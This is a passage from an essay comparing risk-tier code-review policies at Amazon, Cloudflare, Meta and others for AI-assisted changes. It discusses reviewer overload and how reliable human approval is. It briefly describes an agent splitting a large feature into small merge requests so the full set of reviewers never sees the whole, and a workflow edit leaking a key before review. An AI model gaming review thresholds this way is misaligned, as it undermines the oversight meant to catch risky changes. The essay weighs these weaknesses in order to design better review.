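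Amazon's reset comes closest to classifying code by where it executes, because a payment system's code runs with access to payments. But it is based only on the live system. A test for an unimportant internal tool may run in an environment that holds a powerful cloud key, and a list of critical shopping systems wouldn't reveal that. The mandatory peer review for production access that Amazon introduced after the Kiro incident is based more directly on privilege.

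Cloudflare's list of sensitive paths accounts for how code executes only when a folder's name indicates it. A team could add its workflow, build and migration folders to the list so that more AI reviewers check those files, but the list still wouldn't cover a harmless-looking test that runs in a job with too many credentials.

All of these checks may also come too late to stop an edited workflow from leaking a key. Amazon's checks come before deployment, as would Prime Video's. Cloudflare's review starts when an engineer opens a merge request, but Cloudflare doesn't say that the project's other CI jobs wait for the review to finish.

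### Objections and replies

Critics of tiers can use Prime Video's results to argue that size is a poor measure of danger. A size limit also gives authors a reason to split their work. An agent could turn a 300-line feature into four merge requests of 75 lines, each in Cloudflare's lite tier, and the full set of reviewers would never see the whole feature. In Amazon's memo, Terkowitz similarly warns that measuring engineers' work by lines of code can increase complexity if managers turn the count into a target.

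The objection only partly applies to Cloudflare, because it uses size mainly to decide how much to spend on a review, and its path rule takes priority. Size is a sensible guide to spending, since longer changes take longer to read. Splitting a change can also be useful if each part makes sense by itself. The objection is much stronger against a policy that lets small changes merge without review.

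A rule based on AI use has a different weakness, because it depends on engineers disclosing that use. The Amazon engineer who followed bad advice might have typed every line by hand. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would have applied only if the engineer mentioned the advice. Engineers could avoid waiting for a senior colleague by not mentioning such advice, so the rule would slow down honest engineers the most.

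Coding tools can label AI-generated code automatically, and giving each agent a separate account makes its commits easy to identify. Neither method helps when a person copies code or advice from a chat window. Assigning risk tiers by system or file path avoids this problem, because the repository records which files changed whether or not the author is honest about using AI.

The reported sign-off could also have overwhelmed senior engineers. Suppose one senior engineer supports eight colleagues who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes per review, the reviews alone would take ten hours a day. Salesforce, describing its own surge in AI-generated code, says reviewers check changes superficially or approve ones they don't fully understand when a thorough review takes more effort than it seems worth.

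*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) similarly reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval of AI actions unreliable because people are "not terribly consistent" when they have to do it repeatedly. Staffing may add to the pressure. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages.

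Supporters of tiers can answer that tiers are meant to prevent this overload. A rule that sends every AI-assisted change by most of a company's engineers to a few senior people is hardly selective. When Meta assigned an extra reviewer only to diffs that its score ranked among the riskiest 5%, the time to close them rose by less than half a percent. Amazon's reset was also selective, since it covered a list of systems for a limited time. Cloudflare uses AI for the extra review to avoid adding to senior engineers' work, but its first month of data doesn't show how well the AI reviewers perform.
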